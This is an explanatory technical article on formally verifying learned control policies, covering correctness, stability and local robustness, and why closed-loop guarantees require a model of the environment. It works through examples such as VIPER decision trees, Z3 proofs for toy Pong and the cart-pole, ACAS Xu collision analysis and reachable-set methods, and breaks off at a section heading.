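# Verifying correctness, stability and robustness of learned control policies, and when this requires a model of the environment

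## What does it mean to verify a learned control policy?

A control policy is a rule that turns the current state of a system into the next action, such as how hard to brake, which way to push, or how much of a drug to give. Engineers have long written such rules by hand or derived them from equations, whereas a learned policy is produced by training. It is usually a neural network, which is a function with many adjustable numbers, and sometimes a decision tree, which is a sequence of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm adjusts the policy through trial and error to increase a numerical reward. In imitation learning, the algorithm adjusts the policy to copy an expert, which may be a person or another policy.

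Neither kind of training guarantees anything about what the finished policy will do. Verification tries to provide that guarantee by mathematical proof. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes the task as showing that, for all starting states in some set, the policy acting in its environment produces only runs that satisfy a specification.

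### States, actions and the closed loop

The standard small example is the cart-pole, a cart on a straight track with a pole hinged to its top. The pole falls over unless something pushes the cart left or right to move the hinge back under it.

The state of this system is the cart's position x, its velocity v, the pole's angle θ from the vertical and its angular velocity ω. *Cart Pole*, from the documentation of Gymnasium, a library of test environments for reinforcement learning, describes a setup with two actions, a push of fixed force to the left or to the right. Each run starts with all four state variables at random values between −0.05 and 0.05. It ends in failure when the pole leans more than 12° or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre. Each step earns a reward of 1, up to a limit of 200 or 500 steps depending on the version.

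The dynamics are the rule f that gives the next state from the current state and action. For the cart-pole they follow from ordinary mechanics and fit in a few lines. The code of Myriad, another simulation library, computes an intermediate quantity q and from it the pole's angular acceleration α and the cart's acceleration a:

q = (F + mₚ l ω² sin θ) / M

α = (g sin θ − q cos θ) / (l (4/3 − mₚ cos² θ / M))

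a = q − mₚ l α cos θ / M

F is the force of the push, mₚ the mass of the pole, M the combined mass of the cart and pole, l half the pole's length and g the acceleration of gravity. Over a short time step Δt, the position changes by vΔt, the velocity by aΔt, the angle by ωΔt and the angular velocity by αΔt. Dynamics are "known" when they are written down like this, in a form that a program can analyze. Simulator access is weaker, because one can run the environment and observe what happens but doesn't have the equations.

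A policy π for the cart-pole maps the four numbers to "left" or "right". Joined to the dynamics it forms the closed loop,

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, π(sₜ)),

where sₜ is the state at step t. Each action changes the state, and the new state determines the next action. A bad push at one moment may therefore do its damage many steps later.

### Correctness, stability and local robustness

A policy is correct if every run of the closed loop from the allowed starting states meets a stated requirement. In the simplest case the requirement is a set G of permitted states, and correctness means

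sₜ ∈ G for all s₀ ∈ S₀ and all t ≥ 0,

where S₀ is the set of starting states. For the cart-pole, S₀ could be the box in which all four numbers lie between −0.05 and 0.05, and G the states with the pole within 12° and the cart within 2.4 units. Some requirements concern order and timing as well, and for those engineers use temporal logics, formal languages with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Manganaris and colleagues give the example of a robot in an office building that must visit two offices again and again, must never enter the conference room while it is busy, and must reach the break room at least once. Signal temporal logic, a variant for continuous quantities, adds thresholds and time windows, so that one can demand a pole angle below 12° from second 0 to second 10. Correctness is always relative to the requirement that someone wrote down. If the requirement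 leaves something out, a correct policy may still do it.

Checking each state separately is not enough to establish that a policy is correct, because a state can involve no failure yet make one unavoidable. For example, a car that has not hit anything may already be moving too fast to brake before it reaches an obstacle. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* to explain why safety arguments have to follow the policy and environment together over many steps.

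Stability concerns a goal state, such as the pole upright and at rest with the cart in the centre. The textbook definition, which Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, give under the name of asymptotic stability, has two conditions. With the goal state at 0:

- for every radius r > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that any run that starts within δ of the goal stays within r of it for ever;
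- there is a δ′ > 0 such that any run that starts within δ′ of the goal converges to it.

The second condition does not imply the first. Dahleh and colleagues give a counterexample in which a point in the plane always converges to one spot on a circle but can travel round the circle in only one direction. If it starts slightly past the spot, it makes a full lap before coming to rest. A cart-pole controller that behaved this way would converge without being stable, because it would respond to a slight nudge by swinging the pole through a complete turn before balancing it at the top again.

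Most stable systems are stable only from some starting states. The region of attraction is the set of all states from which the closed loop converges to the goal. *Underactuated Robotics* (Tedrake, 2024) illustrates this with a system whose single state variable x changes at the rate −x + x³. At x = 0.5 the rate is −0.375, so the state moves back towards 0, while at x = 2 the rate is +6, so the state moves further away. The region of attraction of x = 0 is everything strictly between −1 and 1. A claim that a policy is stable is of little use without such a region, because the region may be very small.

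Local robustness is a different sort of property. A policy is ε-robust at a state s₀ if

π(s) = π(s₀) for all s within distance ε of s₀.

Here s₀ is any state of interest, not necessarily a starting state. Distance is usually measured as the largest change in any one coordinate, so every number in the state can shift by up to ε at once. If actions are continuous, the action must stay within a bound instead of staying identical. If the cart-pole policy pushes left at some state and is 0.01-robust there, a sensor error of up to 0.01 in each reading cannot make it push right. The formula contains neither the dynamics f nor any later time step. Control engineers also use "robust" to describe a closed loop that keeps its guarantee for every dynamics in a stated set, which is called robust control here.

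### VIPER and the decision tree

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama drew this three-way division in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). They took stability from control theory and local robustness from earlier work on image classifiers. Their contribution was a single type of policy, the decision tree, that they could check for all three properties. They proved correctness for a toy version of the video game Pong, stability for the cart-pole, and local robustness for the Atari version of Pong, whose dynamics they did not have. They write that they studied robustness mainly because it can be checked when the dynamics are unknown. Their definition of stability is looser than the textbook one because it requires only convergence from some region around the goal, but their proof method also establishes the textbook property.

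Their method for obtaining the tree, VIPER, starts from a neural network that already performs well and trains a decision tree to imitate it. Training the tree only on the network's own runs does not work well, because the tree makes slightly different choices and soon reaches states that the network never visited. VIPER therefore runs the tree, looks up the network's action in every state the tree reached, adds these pairs to the training data and trains a new tree, repeating this for many rounds. It also picks training examples in proportion to the gap in expected future reward between the best and worst actions in each state. Safe RL Team's *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, an article that reproduces the toy Pong experiment under the original title, explains the weighting with two snapshots of the game: any move will do when the ball is flying away from the paddle,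 but the wrong move ends the game when the ball is about to land beside it.

The weighting keeps the trees small, which matters because a verifier has to account for every branch. On Atari Pong, VIPER reached a perfect score with 769 nodes, while imitation without the weighting needed 7,967. For a version of the cart-pole task in which the cart must also travel to the right, a single test with two outcomes was enough. The tree can perform somewhat worse than the network it imitates. On half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, a tree of 9,757 nodes earned a reward of 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189. Any proof applies only to the tree, so anyone who wants the guarantee has to deploy the tree.

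### What a verifier takes in and what it returns

A formal verifier is a program that tries to prove or disprove a property for a whole region of states at once. It needs the policy, the specification and the dynamics to check correctness or stability, but only the policy, the state s₀ and the distance ε to check local robustness. Neither kind of check can replace the other. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a certified drug-delivery system, notes that tools that examine a network in isolation cannot establish that the closed loop stays safe over time.

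*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives a practical example of verification. The user writes the dynamics, the policy and the condition to be checked as a single function F of the state, and specifies a box of states, such as those with two coordinates between −2 and 2. The verifier then tries to prove that F is positive everywhere in the box, and returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown".

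A verifier may return "unknown" even when the claim it is checking is true, because its bounds can be too loose to prove it. Suppose the task is to prove that F(x) = x² − x + 1 is positive for all x between 0 and 1. A crude method bounds each term separately. Since x² is at least 0 and −x is at least −1, F is at least 0. This doesn't prove that F is positive, although its true minimum is 0.75. If the interval is cut in half, the same method gives F ≥ 0.5 between 0 and 0.5 and F ≥ 0.25 between 0.5 and 1, which completes the proof. The α,β-CROWN verifier also splits the input region where its bounds are inconclusive and bounds each part again, but it uses much tighter bounds and handles tens of thousands of sub-boxes in parallel on a graphics processor. If time runs out while some boxes are still unresolved, it returns "unknown".

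A verifier is sound if every property it declares proved is true of the model it was given. For verifiers that compute which states the closed loop can reach, Kresse and colleagues define soundness as a condition on the computed set of states, which must include every trajectory that the true system could take. The set may also contain states that the system never reaches. If the set avoids the unsafe region, the policy is safe. If the two overlap, the verifier can't certify the policy, but the policy may still be safe because the set may be too large. Better software can't remove this uncertainty entirely, because reachability is undecidable for sufficiently general hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with sudden switches. This means that no algorithm can correctly determine in every case whether such a system can reach a given state.

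A sound proof also holds only for the system its model describes. Gymnasium's cart runs on a frictionless track, whereas Algorithms Books' *Cart-Pole* lists friction at the hinge and along the track among the problem's parameters. Whether a proof from the frictionless equations carries over to a laboratory cart depends on how far friction moves the real next state from the predicted one, and that distance can't be determined from the proof.

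### Why a perfect score is not a proof

People usually judge a learned policy by running it many times and averaging the reward. Bastani and colleagues did this for toy Pong. Their neural network averaged the maximum reward of 250 over 50 runs, so it lost none of them, and the 31-node decision tree that VIPER extracted from it also played perfectly. They then gave the tree and the game's dynamics to Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical constraints. Z3 found that the tree can lose. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle oscillates and can miss it. The original network does not fail this way, but Bastani and colleagues say they have no way of knowing whether it has other failures.

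A policy that fails from one starting state in a hundred has about a 60% chance of completing 50 random runs without a failure. More runs reduce the failure rate that could go unnoticed, but never to zero, and they test only the mix of starting states that the tester sampled. Directed search, which engineers call falsification, is better than random runs at finding faults, but Manganaris and colleagues point out that a search that finds no counterexample doesn't guarantee that none exists. Runs are also finite, so a cart-pole policy that scores 200 has balanced the pole for 200 steps but could still drop it on the next one.

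In another of the 2018 experiments, the reward measured the wrong thing, so more testing would not have helped. A cart-pole policy earns full reward as long as the pole stays above a given height, even if the cart rocks back and forth forever without settling. When Bastani and colleagues tried to prove stability for a tree with a perfect reward of 200, they found that neither the tree nor the neural network it came from was stable, and they had to train a new tree from a different teacher.

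## Why do correctness and stability need a model of the environment when robustness does not?

Correctness and stability are claims about whole runs, and the environment produces every state after the first, so checking them requires a model of the environment. Local robustness compares the policy's output at one input with its output at nearby inputs, so checking it requires only the policy.

### Where the dynamics enter the formulas

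Correctness requires sₜ ∈ G at every step. The dynamics f don't appear in that condition, but they determine sₜ, because sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, π(sₜ)). Written out, the first two states after the start are

s₁ = f(s₀, π(s₀))

s₂ = f(s₁, π(s₁)) = f( f(s₀, π(s₀)), π( f(s₀, π(s₀)) ) ).

Computing sₜ takes t applications of f. Without f, a verifier can compute the first action, π(s₀), but not the next state, and therefore not the second action.

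Stability depends on f in the same way, because it concerns the limit of sₜ as t grows. It also requires the closed loop to stay at the goal state, 0, once it is there, which means 0 = f(0, π(0)). *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) assumes this. A cart-pole policy that applies no force at the goal meets the condition on a level track but not on a sloping one.

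Local robustness involves no such chain of states. For a decision tree, Bastani and colleagues find the largest ε for which the policy is ε-robust at s₀ by searching for the nearest input for which the tree gives a different action. This calculation uses only the tree's thresholds, the actions at its leaves and the state s₀, so it doesn't need a model of the environment.

If changing the environment can change whether a fixed policy has a property, then examining the policy alone cannot settle whether it has that property. In toy Pong, Z3 found that the 31-node tree could lose. When Bastani and colleagues lengthened the paddle from 8 units to 9 and ran the verifier again, it proved that the same tree never loses. A program that examined only the tree would have given the same answer for both paddles, so it would have been wrong about one of them.

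### Rules for a single decision

Some safety rules can also be checked without a model of the environment. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) calls a check "step-wise" if it covers a single evaluation of the policy. Its example is a robot that measures distances with a laser and chooses between moving forward, left and right. When an obstacle is directly ahead, the policy must never choose "forward", for any sensor noise within a given bound. This rule only relates a set of inputs to a set of permitted outputs, so an ordinary neural network verifier can check it. In such cases the safety check may be equivalent to a check of local robustness.

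A rule of this kind can also compare the outputs for different inputs. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) lists 11 specifications for the controller of a hot rolling mill, which presses steel slabs to a target thickness. One requires a larger reduction in height for a thicker slab, and another requires a lower speed when the rolling force is higher. None of them requires progress towards a goal. Checking that every slab eventually reaches its target thickness would require a model of how steel deforms, because that is a claim about what happens as the mill runs.

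A requirement that covers every step of every run can sometimes be verified without a model of the environment. For example, "the controller never applies more than 10 newtons" follows from a bound on π(s) that holds for all s. The dynamics become necessary when the requirement depends on which states a run reaches.

Checking whether a policy obeys a rule about single decisions doesn't require a model of the environment, but choosing a rule that prevents accidents requires knowledge of the environment. ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, illustrates the difference. Its designers compressed a large table of rules into 45 neural networks, which recommend a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or no turn. Most verification research on these networks has checked single decisions, such as whether the system commands a turn when another aircraft is directly ahead and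 approaching.

*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) instead analyzes whether the system prevents collisions. It adds equations for the motion of both aircraft and makes the favourable assumptions that sensors are perfect, turns are immediate and exact, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. The analysis still found near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation. Finding one usually took less than a minute. In one case the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into that path. A list of rules for single decisions can't exclude such cases in general, because the result of a turn depends on how the aircraft responds and on what the networks command in the following seconds.

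### Two environments that fit the same data

If nobody has written down the dynamics, one might hope to replace them with recordings of the system. A small example shows why recordings alone are not enough. Let the state be a single number x with the goal at 0, and let the policy be u = −0.5x. Consider two possible environments, f₁ and f₂:

f₁: x′ = 1.2x + u

f₂: x′ = 1.2x + u if |x| ≤ 1, and x′ = 1.2x + u + 0.4(x − sign x) if |x| > 1

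Here x′ is the next state, and sign x is 1 for positive x and −1 for negative x. Without control, both environments push the state away from 0. They are identical within a distance of 1 from 0, but beyond that f₂ pushes harder.

With the policy in place, f₁ gives x′ = 1.2x − 0.5x = 0.7x, so every run shrinks towards 0. For x above 1, f₂ gives

x′ = 1.2x − 0.5x + 0.4x − 0.4 = 1.1x − 0.4.

A run that starts at exactly 4 stays there, since 1.1 × 4 − 0.4 = 4. Subtracting 4 from both sides gives x′ − 4 = 1.1(x − 4), so the distance from 4 grows by 10% at every step. A run that starts above 4 therefore moves away for ever. A run that starts between 1 and 4 moves down until it is within 1 of the goal, and from there it shrinks by 30% per step, as it does under f₁. Negative states behave as mirror images. From x = 5 the two runs look like this:

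| Step | State under f₁ | State under f₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 3.50 | 5.10 |
| 2 | 2.45 | 5.21 |
| 3 | 1.72 | 5.33 |
| 4 | 1.20 | 5.46 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 5.61 |

The goal is stable in both environments, but its region of attraction is the whole line under f₁ and only the states with |x| < 4 under f₂. If the requirement is that runs starting within 5 of the goal stay within 5 of it, the policy is correct under f₁ but not under f₂, where the run from x = 5 leaves that range at the first step.

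Suppose that engineers have recorded the system only at states with |x| ≤ 1. Each recording consists of a state, an action and the next state, and every recording fits both environments. More recordings from this range would also fit both, and so would longer runs of the policy, because a run that starts in this range never leaves it. No method can determine from these data whether a run from x = 5 returns to the goal, because it returns in only one of the two environments.

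The policy's sensitivity, by contrast, is the same in both environments and at every state. An error of 0.1 in the input changes the action by 0.05, and this follows from u = −0.5x alone.

### What a proof has to assume

The example shows that to prove that runs starting from x = 5 return, we need assumptions that rule out f₂ and every other environment in which such a run fails to return. It doesn't show that we need the environment's exact equation.

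Suppose the engineers know that the environment has the form x′ = g(x) + u. They don't know g, but they can justify on physical grounds that g(x) always lies between x and 1.4x. Under the policy, the next state lies between 0.5x and 0.9x. The distance from the goal therefore shrinks by at least 10% at every step, so every run converges to 0. This proof applies to f₁, where g(x) = 1.2x, and to infinitely many other environments, including some where g is a complicated curve. It doesn't apply to f₂, where g(5) = 7.6, because that is 1.52 times x and exceeds the 1.4x limit.

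Whether the proof succeeds depends on the chosen range. At g(x) = 1.5x the policy only just holds the state in place, and f₂ reaches that ratio at exactly x = 4. If the engineers could justify only the range from x to 1.6x, that range would include f₂. Not every run converges under f₂, so no sound verifier could prove that every run converges for every environment in the range.

Data can narrow the set of possible environments only when combined with an assumption about the states where no data was recorded. For example, if the engineers can assume that the environment is linear, with x′ = ax + bu, then two noise-free recordings with suitably different inputs determine a and b, and therefore the behaviour at x = 5. This works even if both recordings come from states with |x| ≤ 1, because the same a and b apply at every state.

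Research on verification from data faces the same problem. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate et al., 2026) calls extending guarantees from observed to unobserved behaviour a central challenge, because a finite data set can't contain everything a system might do. *Safety Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression* (Jackson, Laurenti et al., 2020) aims to verify systems from noisy samples without an equation for f. It notes that the problem may be ill-posed if f is completely unknown, so it assumes a bound on a mathematical norm of f, which limits how sharply f can change. In the example, the comparable assumption would be a limit of 1.4 on the slope of g, which would exclude f₂ because the slope of f₂ is 1.6 beyond x = 1. Such a limit is a much weaker assumption than an equation, but it still needs a justification that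 recordings from |x| ≤ 1 can't provide.

### A known equation, a set of dynamics or a simulator

There are three levels of knowledge about the environment, and each supports different conclusions. When the equation for the environment is known, a verifier can calculate what happens to a whole region of states at once. Bak and Tran had such an equation for their idealized aircraft. They found collisions, and they also proved that a version of the system that rounds its inputs to a grid is safe when its own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second.

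With a set of possible dynamics, the verifier has to show that the property holds for every member. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, gives a common form of this,

xₜ₊₁ = Aₜxₜ + Bₜuₜ + cₜ + ωₜ,

where Aₜ, Bₜ and cₜ are known and ωₜ is a disturbance. The probabilities of different disturbances are unknown, but their lower and upper limits are known, so the verifier has to allow for every value in between. Recent work includes this kind of uncertainty in the definition of the problem. Both *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) and *Closing the Loop* (2026) define the system to be verified as a list that contains the controller, the rule for the next state and a set of admissible perturbations. A single known equation is the special case in which the only perturbation is zero. The same proof methods can therefore often handle both grades,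 although a larger set makes the property harder to prove and more likely to be false.

Bastani and colleagues could play Atari Pong in a simulator as often as they liked, but they write that they couldn't verify correctness because they had no model of the game's dynamics.

A simulator is enough to disprove correctness, since one failed run is a counterexample. It can also support a proof if the environment is deterministic, has finitely many states and allows a run to start from any of them, because one can then try every action in every state and write down f as a table. This is impossible with continuous states, and random runs leave gaps that can be hard to notice.

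Bak and Tran measured how large those gaps were for ACAS Xu, which they already knew to be unsafe. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters for each of two situations. When the aircraft flew at the same altitude, a batch contained 17.07 collisions on average. When they started at different altitudes and converged, the average was 0.07, so at least 93 of the 100 batches contained no collisions. An engineer who ran only one of those batches would probably have concluded that the system was safe in that situation. The collisions found by simulation all involved a slow aircraft, flying at no more than 343 feet per second, whereas the analysis with equations found one at 964.1 feet per second. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) makes the general point that conclusions from simulation depend strongly on how well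 the sampled conditions cover and represent those in which the system will operate.

Some methods train a neural network to act as a certificate, such as a Lyapunov function or a barrier certificate. Manganaris and colleagues list not needing an explicit model as an advantage of these methods, but add that training on a finite set of runs doesn't guarantee that the resulting function has the required properties at every state. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, separates training from checking. Samples of the dynamics are enough to train the certificate, but the solver that then checks it uses full knowledge of the model. A simulator can therefore provide the data for a candidate certificate, but proving that the certificate is valid requires an equation or some other assumption about the states that weren't sampled.

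### Local robustness and robust control

The claim that robustness needs no model is true only of local robustness. Bastani and colleagues warn in a footnote that their definition differs from the one in control theory. Robust control requires that

for every f in a set F, every run of sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, π(sₜ)) from the starting states meets the requirement.

Correctness or stability under uncertain dynamics means that the property holds for every f in a set F of possible dynamics, so it can't be stated without describing F. *Feasibility and Regularity Analysis of Safe Stabilizing Controllers under Uncertainty* (2023) treats the true dynamics as unknown but still assumes that a worst-case or probabilistic description of them is available.

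Local robustness doesn't imply robust control. If F contains f₁ and f₂, the policy u = −0.5x returns the state to 0 from every start with |x| < 4 in both environments, but it fails from x = 5 under f₂, even though its sensitivity is equally low there. Whether small errors compound also depends on f. Suppose x is positive and the sensor always reads 0.1 too low, which weakens the correction by 0.05 at each step. Under f₁ the state settles at about 0.17 instead of 0, which may not matter. Under f₂ the point beyond which runs diverge moves from 4 to 3.5, so a run from 3.6 that would have returned with a perfect sensor now diverges. Marzari and colleagues warn that a policy can be locally robust at every step of a run and still become unsafe as errors compound.

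Robust control doesn't imply local robustness either. A cart-pole policy that can only push left or right has to switch between the two somewhere, and close to the switching point an arbitrarily small change in the input can reverse the action. The same policy might still balance the pole for every pole mass within a wide range.

Other papers use "robustness" more loosely. *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification* (2025) uses it to mean how reliably the policy and its environment together converge to the goal, and searches for "trap" states that could capture a run before it gets there. This is a property of the closed loop, so proving it requires taking the dynamics into account.

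## How is correctness proved when the dynamics are known?

The most direct way to prove correctness is to write the policy and the dynamics as one logical formula and let a solver search for a run that breaks the requirement. Bastani and colleagues did this for a toy version of Pong.

### Toy Pong as a formula

Toy Pong has a paddle at the bottom of the screen and walls on the other three sides. Its state consists of five numbers: the ball's position (x, y), its velocity (v_x, v_y) and the paddle's position x_p. At each step the policy moves the paddle left, moves it right or keeps it still. There is no friction and every bounce is perfectly elastic, so the ball's horizontal and vertical speeds stay constant. The player loses when the ball reaches y = 0 at a distance of L or more from x_p, where L is half the paddle's length. Bastani and colleagues used a screen 30 units wide and 20 high,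 with L = 4 and a vertical ball speed between 1 and 2 units per step.

The policy and the dynamics are both piecewise linear. The 31-node tree has 15 tests and 16 leaves, and the action is constant within each leaf. The ball's motion also divides into a few cases, such as free flight, a bounce off a side wall and a bounce off the paddle. For each combination of a leaf and a case, a linear rule gives the next state. When the ball is in free flight and the tree chooses "right", for example, the rule is

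x′ = x + v_x, y′ = y + v_y, x_p′ = x_p + p,

where p is the distance the paddle moves in one step and the velocities stay the same. If S₁, …, Sₖ are the regions of the state space in which a single rule applies, and βᵢ holds the coefficients of the rule for Sᵢ, then one step of the game is the condition

φₜ: for every i from 1 to k, if sₜ₋₁ ∈ Sᵢ then sₜ = βᵢᵀsₜ₋₁.

Writing out this condition for t = 1, t = 2 and so on is called unrolling the closed loop.

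The requirement that the policy never loses covers infinitely many steps, but the formula has to be finite. Bastani and colleagues solved this with an induction. Let Y₀ be the set of states with the ball in the upper half of the screen. They prove that a ball that starts in Y₀ is back in Y₀ within

t_max = ⌈2 × 20 / 1⌉ = 40 steps.

A missed ball ends the game, so a ball that comes back was not missed. The same argument then applies from the state in which it came back, and so on indefinitely. Forty steps are enough because even the slowest ball takes at most 20 steps to fall from the top to the bottom and 10 more to climb back to the middle. The proof assumes a minimum vertical speed because without one, a ball could take arbitrarily long to return, and no fixed number of steps would be enough.

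The complete claim is

ψ: if φ₁, …, φ₄₀ all hold and s₀ ∈ Y₀, then at least one of s₁, …, s₄₀ is in Y₀.

Z3 takes the negation of ψ and searches for 41 states that follow the dynamics and start in the upper half but never return to it. If it finds them, they describe a lost game. If it proves that none exist, the policy is correct. To make the search easier, Bastani and colleagues considered only balls that start out falling, and required only that the ball moves upwards again within the 40 steps, since nothing can stop a rising ball from reaching the upper half.

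Every run passes through one region per step. Even counting only the 16 leaves, there are 16⁴⁰ possible sequences over 40 steps, or about 10⁴⁸, too many for Z3 to try one at a time. Instead, Z3 chooses regions for some of the steps and checks whether the resulting linear inequalities have a common solution. If they don't, it finds the choices that conflict and rules out every sequence that contains them.

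### The counterexample and its repair

Despite the tree's perfect test score, Z3 found the losing run described earlier. Bastani and colleagues examined this run by hand and found a region of states where the tree took a clearly poor action. They added a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in that region, and the verifier then proved that the policy never loses. Their other repair was the longer paddle mentioned in the previous section. Each check took just under 5 seconds.

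The extra test is more useful outside a game because it changes the policy, whereas the longer paddle changes the environment, which engineers often can't do. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper asked why changing the paddle was preferable to changing the policy, and whether further counterexamples might exist. The proofs that followed the two repairs rule out further counterexamples.

The formula for φₜ printed in the paper mistakenly joins the k rules with "or" instead of "and". A state lies in only one region, so the rule for any other region has a false condition and is automatically true. With "or", one true rule makes the whole of φₜ true, whatever the next state is. Another reviewer noticed this, and Safe RL Team's reproduction of the experiment confirmed that "and" is needed. The mistake probably didn't affect the published result. If the program had contained it, Z3 could have used any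 sequence of states as a "run" and would have reported a counterexample every time, even after the repairs.

The reproduction took fewer than 300 lines of code. It splits each step into a paddle part, which comes from the tree, and a ball part, which the programmer writes by hand. Its tree was considerably larger than the original, and the check took about 38 seconds on a laptop. The paper doesn't give the paddle's speed, so the reproduction had to supply one. At 1 unit per step, the paddle is sometimes too slow to catch the ball under any policy, and a quick calculation showed that it needs a speed of at least 1.5. Safe RL Team calls it a "very strong assumption" that the exact dynamics are available as a piecewise linear function.

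### The cart-pole proof and its limits

Bastani and colleagues also proved a form of correctness for the cart-pole task in which the cart travels to the right. The pole must never lean further than a chosen limit when all four state variables start between −0.05 and 0.05. Z3 proved this for the single-test tree in 1.5 seconds.

This result is much weaker than the one for Pong, for two reasons. First, the cart-pole has no equivalent of the ball's return to the upper half, so they unrolled only ten steps, while a test run lasts 200. Second, the equations contain sines, cosines and products of variables, which they replaced with a linear approximation, sₜ₊₁ ≈ Asₜ + Baₜ, where aₜ is the action. The approximation is good while the pole is nearly upright, but the proof doesn't bound its error, so it strictly applies only to the linear system and not to the cart-pole. They suggest that later work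 could remove both limits by finding a set of states that the system can't leave and by enclosing the true dynamics between piecewise linear upper and lower bounds.

Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues (2019), in *MoËT*, repeated the proof with the same ten steps and the same linear approximation for a more flexible type of policy. It consists of several decision trees, called experts, and a linear rule that decides which tree to use in each state. All of their policies passed. Policies with two experts took between 5.5 and 11.7 seconds to verify, and some with eight took up to 336 seconds. (Both papers print the requirement as "the run starts in the permitted box and the pole stays up", where they need "if the run starts in the permitted box, the pole stays up". Read literally, any state outside the box would be a violation.)

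Solvers like Z3 work well with decision trees because a tree is already a set of logical rules. Vasic and colleagues write that translating neural networks directly into logical formulas doesn't scale to networks of reasonable size.

### Reachable sets for neural policies

For neural networks, most tools therefore follow a set of states through time. One cycle works as follows:

1. Enclose the current states in a set X. At the start, this is the set of permitted starting states.
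2. Compute bounds on every action that the network can choose for a state in X.
3. Push the states and actions through the dynamics to get a set X′ that contains every possible next state.
4. Check whether X′ touches the unsafe region. If not, continue from X′.

If the sets avoid the unsafe region at every step up to a given time, so does every run up to that time. To prove that the system reaches a goal, the whole final set must lie inside the goal region. In continuous time, the tool must also enclose the states the system passes through between decisions. Manganaris and colleagues also describe a backward version, which starts from the unsafe region and computes the states from which the system could enter it.

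The second step uses the structure of the network. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and applies a simple nonlinear function, often the ReLU function max(0, z). Suppose the verifier knows that z lies between −1 and 1. Then

0.5z ≤ max(0, z) ≤ 0.5z + 0.5,

so it can replace the ReLU with the band between these two parallel lines. Repeating this through all the layers gives an upper and a lower bound on the action. The band includes values that the ReLU never produces, which is one source of error.

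A more serious error can arise in the third step. Take f₁ from the previous section, x′ = 1.2x + u, with the same policy u = −0.5x, and suppose that x lies between 0.9 and 1.1. A simple verifier bounds the two parts separately:

1.2x ∈ [1.08, 1.32]

u ∈ [−0.55, −0.45]

x′ ∈ [1.08 − 0.55, 1.32 − 0.45] = [0.53, 0.87].

Under this policy x′ = 0.7x, so the exact range for the next state is much narrower, [0.63, 0.77]. The verifier didn't track how the action depends on the state, so it got 0.53 by combining 1.2x for x = 0.9 with the action for x = 1.1, although x can't have both values at once.

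The next cycle starts from the enlarged interval, so the error compounds. The true interval shrinks by 30% per step, whereas the computed one grows by 70%:

| Step | Exact interval | Interval from separate bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0.90, 1.10] | [0.90, 1.10] |
| 1 | [0.63, 0.77] | [0.53, 0.87] |
| 2 | [0.44, 0.54] | [0.20, 0.78] |
| 3 | [0.31, 0.38] | [−0.15, 0.83] |
| 4 | [0.22, 0.26] | [−0.60, 1.08] |
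| 5 | [0.15, 0.18] | [−1.25, 1.59] |

If states with |x| ≥ 1.5 are unsafe, this verifier cannot prove safety at step 5, even though every real run is close to 0 by then. By step 10 its interval is about 40 units wide, which is still sound but too wide to be useful.

Boxes cause a further loss of precision when there are several state variables. If the dynamics rotate or shear a box, the result is no longer a box, and the verifier has to enclose it in a larger one at every step, which engineers call the wrapping effect. Manganaris and colleagues report that early tools for neural policies, which enclosed the network's outputs in boxes, often had large errors of this kind.

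### Keeping the link between state and action

The remedy is to describe the state and the action with the same symbols. In the example, write the state as

x = 1 + 0.1e, where e can be any number between −1 and 1.

The action is then u = −0.5 − 0.05e, and the next state is

x′ = 1.2(1 + 0.1e) − 0.5 − 0.05e = 0.7 + 0.07e.

This gives exactly [0.63, 0.77], because the two terms in e partly cancel. A set in this form, with a centre and a fixed direction for each symbol, is called a zonotope. In two dimensions it is a polygon that looks the same when rotated by 180 degrees. Unlike a box, it can tilt and stretch with the dynamics.

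A neural network doesn't calculate exactly −0.5x, but a verifier may be able to prove that its action always lies within 0.02 of −0.5x on the current interval. This bound accounts for the network's nonlinearity and preserves the cancellation. The next state is then 0.7 + 0.07e plus an error of at most 0.02, so it lies in [0.61, 0.79].

Star sets use the same form, but linear inequalities can restrict the symbols. This suits ReLU networks. When a ReLU's input z can be positive or negative, the verifier can split the set exactly into two parts, one with the condition z ≥ 0 and the other with z ≤ 0. The number of sets can grow large after many splits.

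A Taylor model consists of a polynomial in the symbols and an interval that contains the remaining error, which makes it suitable for nonlinear dynamics. For instance, if the angle of a pole is θ = 0.1e radians, then sin θ equals 0.1e with an error of at most 0.00017. The sine, the angle in the rest of the equations and the action all still depend on the same e. Some tools approximate the network in this way too. Manganaris and colleagues credit Sherlock, a 2019 tool, with improving precision by replacing the network with a polynomial instead of only bounding its outputs.

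Errors still accumulate with all of these methods, but more slowly. When a set grows too large, a tool can split the starting states into smaller boxes, as α,β-CROWN does, but the number of boxes rises quickly with the number of state variables. Halving the range of each of 12 variables would produce 4,096 boxes.

### Barrier certificates and unbounded time

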